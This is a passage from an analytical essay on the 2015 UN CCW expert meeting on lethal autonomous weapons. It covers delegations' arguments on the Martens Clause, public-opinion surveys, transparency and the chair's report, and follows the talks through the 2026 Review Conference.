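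The airliner case gives opponents of LAWS only limited support. The passengers were innocent, and the court did not object to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board. Enemy soldiers are more like the attackers. The case does help opponents answer Canada's question to the panel about the dignity of people whose lives autonomous weapons could save. Under the German court's reasoning, a government cannot justify treating one group as objects simply by saving a larger group. Someone who rejects that reasoning will find Canada's question much harder to answer.

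Canada also asked whether LAWS should be viewed as "independent, human-like agents". Karolina Zawieska had spoken about this kind of language and the need to distinguish the human from the merely human-like. She observed that the delegations appeared to agree on leaving life-and-death decisions to humans. These two points are in some tension, because complaining that a machine "decides" who dies already describes it a little like a person. Lin warned that critics who described machines this way might hold a tool to a standard meant for people.

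The Holy See warned of "deresponsabilization, dehumanization, and depoliticization" in a ten-page statement, of which its delegate read a shorter version, and said it envisaged a prohibition. Ghana wanted states to ban the weapons before anyone had fully developed them. Wareham lists Ghana, Bolivia and Palestine as backing a pre-emptive ban for the first time that week.

### The Martens Clause

Greece asked what the legal basis for a ban would be if, "for the sake of argument", LAWS could fully comply with IHL. It was uncomfortable with letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but could think of only one relevant legal principle, the Martens Clause. This clause, from the Hague Convention of 1899, says that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience continue to protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. Greece asked whether such a general principle was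 enough to produce new binding rules, and answered, "We have our doubts."

Human Rights Watch considered the clause highly relevant because it thought the moral objections mattered much more than the technical question of compliance. Human Rights Watch (2018) later urged CCW states to make the clause a central element of their talks. Ireland said the decisive question might be whether the weapons were acceptable under the principles of humanity. The United States also addressed the clause but warned delegates not to conflate legal and ethical issues.

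Most surprisingly, Russia described the clause as "an integral part of customary international law", which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, and as "a very significant barrier". Wareham wrote that it was a barrier to *limiting* the weapons, but she probably meant developing them, since she counted Russia among the delegations that took the clause seriously. Russia did not ask for a ban. The day before, it had said that human involvement should increase as weapons became more autonomous, but had also warned that politically biased judgments about good and bad weapons could create criteria outside IHL. The public conscience might well be such a criterion.

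Lin thought critics would have to explain what made LAWS evil in themselves, as many people consider poison or blinding lasers to be. He suggested a new argument, that the weapons might be too accurate. If their shots killed a larger share of the people they hit, deaths could exceed humanitarian guidelines on unnecessary suffering. And since a robot has no life to protect, it might not need to shoot to kill. Without better arguments, he said, appeals to dignity and conscience would amount to a "yuck" factor, which people had once felt about blood transfusions. But he thought a sound objection to the weapons in themselves would outlast any technical one, because better engineering could not resolve it.

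### What the public thinks

Campaigners had some evidence about the public conscience from a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), she recalls that most respondents opposed the weapons, including most military personnel, and that those who were unsure leaned towards caution.

Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania challenged this kind of evidence on Thursday afternoon. His slides appeared as CNAS's *Presentation on Public Opinion and Security Issues of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz 2016), the full study later published in *Research & Politics*, reports two survey experiments with Americans. Horowitz randomly gave people different versions of a question and compared their answers. The versions differed in context, such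 as whether other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons and whether using them would protect American troops.

Both kinds of context made people more favourable. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report on a later lecture in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, quotes Horowitz as saying that moral qualms "go away" once people hear that adversaries have the technology. The likely reason is that people asked a bare question judge the weapon by itself, while people given a scenario compare it with losing a soldier or facing a stronger enemy. On this evidence, majority opposition to killer robots in the abstract does not show that the public conscience is settled.

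Peter Asaro, a philosopher from ICRAC, objected immediately. In *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, Asaro (2015) agreed with Horowitz that public opinion was not the same as public conscience, since majorities can want unjust things. But he complained that Horowitz had not given enough detail about his methods, and he thought the questions mixed up opinions about autonomous weapons with the wish to protect troops and defend one's country.

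Asaro preferred a survey that the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group, had presented at a lunchtime event on Tuesday. The survey offered more alternatives, including remotely operated weapons, and asked people for their reasons. Supporters of autonomous weapons most often wanted to save their own side's soldiers, which fits Horowitz's findings. Opponents mainly thought it wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions. Sierra Leone also responded to Horowitz's survey, and Russia supported the comments others made about it.

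Asaro's request for alternatives was fair, because people may support autonomous weapons less if a remotely operated drone could also protect troops. *How to Engage the Public* (2015) similarly distinguishes questions about a technology from questions about a particular use of it, and warns that the second kind can bias answers about whether the technology is ethical. But governments always choose weapons in some context, so Horowitz's questions were at least as realistic as Carpenter's. His result also doesn't count only against a ban, because if Americans want these weapons out of fear that others will have them, some might prefer a treaty that stopped everyone.

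Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment in Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Information about targeting risks affected people similarly in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. Lin's objection would apply even to a perfect survey, because the public can be uninformed or wrong.

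### Arms races, swarms and armed groups

Horowitz shared the security panel with Monika Chansoria and Jean-Marc Rickli. Sri Lanka's ambassador, who presided over it, spoke of a "revolution" in national, regional and international security. Several delegations feared that LAWS would make wars more likely. Pakistan said they would encourage states to go to war, since a government that risks few of its own soldiers has less reason to hold back.

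In 2013, in passages that the ICRC reproduces in its casebook, Heyns had objected to phrases such as "riskless war" because they seemed to refer only to the lives of those with the technology. He expected the risk to move to the opposing side, including its civilians, at least at first. He then expected other states to buy or build their own weapons, perhaps with less care for IHL. China also worried that developing countries without LAWS would become the victims. The World Council of Churches remarked that such countries had said very little at the meeting.

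Rickli took questions about the balance between offence and defence and about swarms, which are large groups of weapons that attack together. China asked him to elaborate on swarming, which its delegate understood as an attack on a country or city by weapons massed like insects. Such an attack could succeed because a defender has only so many guns and interceptors, and if enough cheap drones arrive at once, some will get through. A country that fears this may decide to strike first, before it loses its own forces. Asaro told the session that autonomous weapons would increase the risk of pre-emptive attacks, "up to and including nuclear weapons".

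Austria asked Rickli about offensive and defensive uses. Autonomy can also strengthen the defence, as it does in guns such as Phalanx, which use it to stop incoming missiles. But software that picks out an approaching drone may also help a drone pick out a tank, and a neighbouring state cannot easily see which use an army is developing. Deterrence works badly if a victim cannot trace an attack to the state behind it, a danger that Greece raised.

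Iraq's delegate said Islamic State forces had acquired armed drones on the black market, and asked how governments could keep LAWS away from terrorists. Jordan supported the question, and Sierra Leone shared the concern. Poland had already called for controls to prevent transfers of the systems and their components to "undesirable end users", according to Morley. Preventing transfers would be easier for large missiles than for small drones, which an armed group could assemble from commercial parts and copied software. Russia reminded the session that states had agreed the previous year not to discuss drones.

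## What did the chair report, and what did states do next?

The last session, on Friday morning, began with transparency, meaning how much governments should tell one another about the autonomous weapons they are developing and how they review those weapons. Germany, as chair, had given the subject its own panel because it saw it as a way to move the talks forward, according to Boulanin. This was a modest request, since a government can share information without giving up any weapon.

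### The argument about transparency

Sarah Knuckey told delegates that more openness would let countries base their discussions on evidence, but that openness alone could not answer the legal and ethical questions they had raised during the week.

Ian Anthony's institute in Stockholm had found little public information about the development of autonomous weapons, though he pointed out that more might exist. He suggested creating a national focal point to collect information systematically. He also wanted governments to talk more often, because he thought annual consultations were too rare to keep up momentum, and to examine the critical functions of weapons already in use, so that they had something concrete to compare. The ICRC had made much the same suggestion about existing weapons on Tuesday.

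Jeroen van den Hoven spoke about "value-sensitive" design, in which engineers consider moral requirements from the start instead of checking a finished product against them. He thought it was unrealistic to expect machines to make the moral assessments that humans make.

Ten states responded. Germany thought the CCW might begin by giving governments a common way to set out their national policies. Sweden liked the idea of focal points and offered to work on the proposals with others. Poland suggested looking at transfer controls and best practices. But China, India, Russia and Belarus called the focus on transparency premature, and Cuba and Sierra Leone wanted to know what the weapons were before discussing transparency. Russia also doubted that countries developing the technology would reveal much, since they had commercial interests and a competitive advantage to protect.

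India went further and warned that states would legitimise the production of these weapons by discussing only transparency. The warning has some merit, because governments that agree on how to report a weapon have more or less accepted that some of them will have it. But a ban would need transparency too, because no government will trust a ban unless it can see what its rivals are building.

Wareham records that Biontino then opened the discussion of next steps by noting "widespread" calls to focus on transparency. That overstated support among the ten states that had just spoken, six of which thought it was too early. He may have had the rest of the week in mind, since Boulanin also counts Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and, to some extent, the United States among the supporters.

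### What governments wanted next

Twenty-eight states spoke about the way ahead, and none opposed further talks at the CCW. At least a dozen explicitly supported a GGE, the more formal format. The table gives the main positions, based on Wareham's summaries.

| State | Preferred format | What it wanted to work on |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | GGE | A binding ban, with a report from the group to the 2016 Review Conference |
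| Austria | GGE | Legal questions, including weapon reviews, the Martens Clause and meaningful human control |
| Germany | GGE | Transparency measures |
| Netherlands | GGE | Meaningful human control, command and control, and peer review under Article 36 |
| Finland | GGE | Critical functions, or how people and systems interact |
| Switzerland | Any format, including a GGE | Practical results, such as best practices for weapon reviews |
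| United States | Informal meetings or a GGE | A document on weapon reviews, as an interim step |
| France | The existing mandate | Human control and responsibility |
| India | The existing mandate; cautious about a GGE | Common ground among the delegations |
| United Kingdom | Another informal meeting | Weapon reviews, without new guidelines or legislation |

Supporting a GGE did not necessarily mean supporting a ban. Pakistan wanted the group to prepare the way for a treaty, while Germany wanted it to propose transparency measures. Human Rights Watch asked for three to four weeks of formal work in 2016, leading to negotiations on a sixth CCW protocol.

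Seven of the states present wanted a pre-emptive ban. Cuba and Pakistan repeated their calls on Friday, and Bolivia made its statement after Biontino had presented his draft report. Ecuador, Ghana, the Holy See and Palestine had spoken in favour earlier in the week. Egypt also supported a ban but did not attend. Ghana's closing statement was narrower than its Thursday one. It spoke of a convention against weapons that could not meet the basic standards of humanitarian and human rights law, and a state could argue that its own weapon met those standards.

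Croatia wanted delegates to keep a future binding instrument in mind, and Colombia suggested multilateral regulation to keep humans in control at all times. South Korea thought states needed common understandings before any ban. Canada considered existing international law broad enough to deal with the weapons.

The United States made the most specific proposal for that November. It wanted states to agree on an outcome document, perhaps a set of best practices or a political declaration, that described a review process for all new weapons. The American delegation stressed that the document would not endorse LAWS and would require a government to review such a weapon only if it was considering acquiring one. But the delegation also repeated that it was too early to determine where the discussions might lead, because the CCW had spent only nine days on the subject in two years. These positions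 are in some tension, since a document on national reviews would have steered the talks towards them.

The United States already reviewed its weapons, so the proposal would have required little new work from it. Other countries would have had more to do, since most still had to develop a review procedure from scratch, according to Boulanin. Pakistan saw no need to discuss reviews at the CCW and called them a "purely national exercise". The ICRC repeated that reviews were no substitute for considering international options.

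Some delegations were more concerned with who took part. India said the question was now "not input from outside, but common ground inside", and that the meetings might no longer need outside experts. China wanted to involve all CCW parties and wondered whether other forums might also discuss the weapons. Zambia asked for money to help more states attend. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Sierra Leone pointed to the human rights aspects.

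### Biontino's report

On Friday afternoon the eight friends of the chair summed up their sessions, and Biontino presented a draft of his report. India, Cuba, the United States and others commented on it, and the meeting closed just before six o'clock. The delegations did not adopt the report, because it was the chair's personal account rather than a formal outcome document. Wareham gives its length as both 27 and 28 pages. Biontino had already delivered parts of it before each session that week.

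Biontino's report contains both the views of particular speakers or groups of states and his own judgment of what views the participants as a whole shared, and the two are easy to confuse.

Biontino's most important judgment, near the end of his report, is that "certain areas of common understanding emerged from the discussion", aquotation given by Boulanin. These areas included "a rejection of fully autonomous weapons systems" that decide on the use of force "against humans without human intervention".

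The rejection is narrower than it may sound. A gun that shoots down missiles does not use force against humans, at least not directly, and a weapon with a supervisor who can stop it might not count as fully autonomous. Biontino also does not say what rejecting these weapons involves. A government could reject them by supporting a treaty, by promising not to build them, or just by stating its opposition in Geneva.

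The sentence also resembles the position of Biontino's own government. The German delegation said on Friday that it would not accept an autonomous system making life-and-death decisions alone, "without any possibility for a human intervention". Many other delegations had said similar things, so the resemblance does not make his account wrong, but he was summarising a debate in which his country had taken a side.

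Biontino also made a judgment about human control in general. His draft, as quoted by Crootof, found what "seems to be a widespread understanding" that a weapon needs "some kind of human control" to be legally and ethically acceptable. This judgment covers every weapon, including those aimed at objects, but it is more cautious. The phrase "some kind" doesn't settle anything the delegations had argued about on Tuesday.

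Biontino noted in the draft that several states doubted that the concept of meaningful human control added anything and found it "too vague, subjective and unclear". Their opinion does not contradict his finding, because a state can want humans in control and still dislike the phrase.

Another passage in the draft says that meaningful human control may be useful as a policy while the technology has shortcomings, but advises against making it a legal criterion because this could bring ambiguity into the existing law on targeting. Crootof quotes the passage without naming a speaker. It was probably an argument from one of the legal experts, because the states had not agreed on it.

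Crootof illustrates the worry with a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a pilot on board. If the law required a human to be able to call off every attack until the last moment, the commander might have to send the bomber, even if the munition would endanger fewer civilians.

In his closing summary for UN Geneva, Biontino said he believed the meeting had achieved its task. It had fulfilled its mandate, which was only to discuss the questions.

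### How much did states agree on?

Good evidence supports Biontino's claim of common understanding. Nobody at the meeting argued for removing humans from decisions about force. In its closing statement, CNAS (2015), the think tank that employed Scharre, described "an emerging consensus that human control and judgment is needed". It also warned against "rushing to judgment", so it was not trying to hurry states into a ban. Boulanin reports similar views among the large military powers. China, France, India and the United States did not want decisions on force to escape human control or judgment, and Russia spoke of the "unacceptability of losing control".

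But many governments said nothing. Of the ninety states that attended, forty spoke in Monday's general debate or Friday's closing exchange, by Wareham's lists. A few others, such as Norway, spoke only in the sessions in between. Wareham writes that two-thirds of the states in the opening debate referred to the need for meaningful, effective or adequate human control. That is about 21 states, less than a quarter of those present. Boulanin warns against taking the silence of the others as endorsement. Some may not have had a policy yet.

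Israel had said on Monday that states should keep an open mind about the benefits of future systems, but it does not appear on Wareham's list of speakers in Friday's exchange.

Russia drew a much narrower conclusion than Biontino. It told delegates that they agreed only that everyone must abide by IHL. It saw "widespread interest" in keeping humans involved as weapons became more autonomous, but it still had questions about what "meaningful" control was and promised to do "serious homework".

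Russia and Biontino both noticed the interest in human control at the meeting, but disagreed about whether it amounted to an understanding. The disagreement mattered because agreeing to respect IHL required nothing new of Russia, which was already bound by it, while an agreed rejection of certain weapons could have become the basis for a new rule. Russia could block such a rule under the CCW's consensus procedure. On balance, "common understanding" fairly described what most speakers had said, but was too strong for the meeting as a whole.

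### The decisions of 2015 and 2016

The CCW parties took up the question again at their annual meeting in November 2015. Germany, Ireland, Poland and Switzerland were among those that wanted a GGE in 2016. Boulanin reports that France, the United Kingdom and the United States thought this was premature and preferred to negotiate the group's mandate at the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016. CCW states hold a review conference about every five years to examine the whole treaty. The American position had hardened a little since April, when the delegation was flexible about the format.

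The delegations agreed to hold a third informal meeting from 11 to 15 April 2016, with a chair's summary as its outcome, according to Reaching Critical Will. Biontino was to chair it and again report in his personal capacity. The plan looked much like 2015's, except that participants could now agree by consensus on recommendations for the Review Conference. It is more embarrassing for a government to reject a recommendation that its own diplomats accepted a few months before than to ignore a chair's personal report.

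UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations and belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reported that the participants used this power and unanimously recommended creating a GGE. The group was to meet for six weeks in 2017 and 2018 and consider "possible recommendations of options" for addressing the weapons. UNA-UK welcomed this but wanted more concrete action than exploring options. It also reported that 14 states now backed a ban, up from the nine that Boulanin had listed in March.

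The Review Conference created the GGE in December 2016, and the group first met in November 2017. This gave Austria, Germany, Pakistan and the others the format they wanted, about a year later than they had hoped. The group had no mandate to negotiate the ban that Pakistan and other states supported.

### The position in 2026

States still had no treaty ten years later. Before the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of its main committees, proposed that they start negotiating one. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft mandate with fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries from different regions had proposed a faster schedule, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027.

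Support for new law had grown a great deal since 2015. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). This figure is not directly comparable with the seven states that called for a ban at the 2015 meeting, because a binding instrument could restrict some autonomous weapons and allow others.

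The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that states agreed to open a path towards an international agreement to regulate the weapons. Most favoured a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

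The two descriptions are compatible, since states can agree to look for common rules without promising to negotiate a binding ban.
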